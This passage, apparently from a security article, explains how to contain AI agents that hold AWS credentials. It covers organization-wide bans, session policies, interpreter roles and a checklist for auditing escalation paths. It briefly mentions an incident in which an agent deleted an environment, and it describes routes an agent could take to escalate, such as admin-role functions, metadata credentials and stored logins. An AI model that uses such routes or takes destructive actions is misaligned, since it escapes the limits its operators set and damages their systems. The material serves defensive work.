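Most ordinary machine roles (96% or 97%) have no known path to administrator access, and most agents have no reason to look for one. A company can also block some of the remaining paths in all its AWS accounts at once. Datadog gives the example of an organization-wide policy that forbids creating access keys, which prevents an agent from making a new key for a more powerful user. The ban is especially useful against an agent that switches roles, because it also applies to the other roles in the account.

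This argument is good for a single machine role in AWS, but weaker for developer logins, pipelines and companies with dozens of agents. Organization-wide bans also don't apply in the management account, where 14% of organizations run machines, and banning one escalation method leaves the others open.

Nobody has published how many companies use these bans against escalation. Datadog found that 96% of organizations use AWS Organizations, the service that makes such bans possible, but only 2.3% of those it checked for data perimeters built one with this kind of policy. This suggests that many companies have the feature but make little use of it. It doesn't prove that bans on escalation are rare, because data perimeters serve a different purpose, keeping outsiders away from data.

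### Narrowing a session

A company can also give an agent only part of a role. In AWS, a program that requests a role's temporary credentials can attach a session policy, which limits what those credentials can do. The agent then has only the permissions that both policies allow:

session's permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

Narrowing a session can prevent a lot of ordinary damage. If the session in the Kiro incident had excluded deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted the environment with those credentials. But narrowing prevents escalation only if none of the remaining permissions allow it. An agent that can only replace and run one function's code can still gain full control if that function has an administrator role. A session with hundreds of permissions might be harmless if they only allow listing things.

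The AgentCore interpreters create the same problem. Even if a session policy allows an agent only to run code in one interpreter, that code can do everything the interpreter's role allows, because the policy limits the agent's credentials and not the interpreter's.

A narrowed session also doesn't limit an agent that can get the full credentials some other way. An agent on a virtual machine may be able to get the machine role's credentials from the metadata service, and one on a laptop may be able to read the developer's stored login. The agent therefore has to run somewhere it can't reach the metadata service or a stored login.

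The average rate can't settle whether a particular role is safe, so whoever sets up the agent has to check the role itself:

1. List the permissions that remain after the session policy and any organization-wide limits.
2. Pick out those that change policies, create credentials, pass a role or run code as another identity.
3. Find out which identities these permissions can reach and what those identities can do, then repeat the check for each of them.
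4. Look for other credentials that the agent could obtain from the place where it runs.

A tool that maps who can become whom can do much of this, but it misses some paths. Suppose that a role has a 3.5% chance of allowing escalation, and that the tool misses 29% of such roles, the share of public test paths that PMapper missed, and raises no false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

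(0.035 × 0.29) / (0.035 × 0.29 + 0.965) ≈ 0.01

For a developer's login that starts with a 25% chance, the same clean result would still leave a chance of about 9%.
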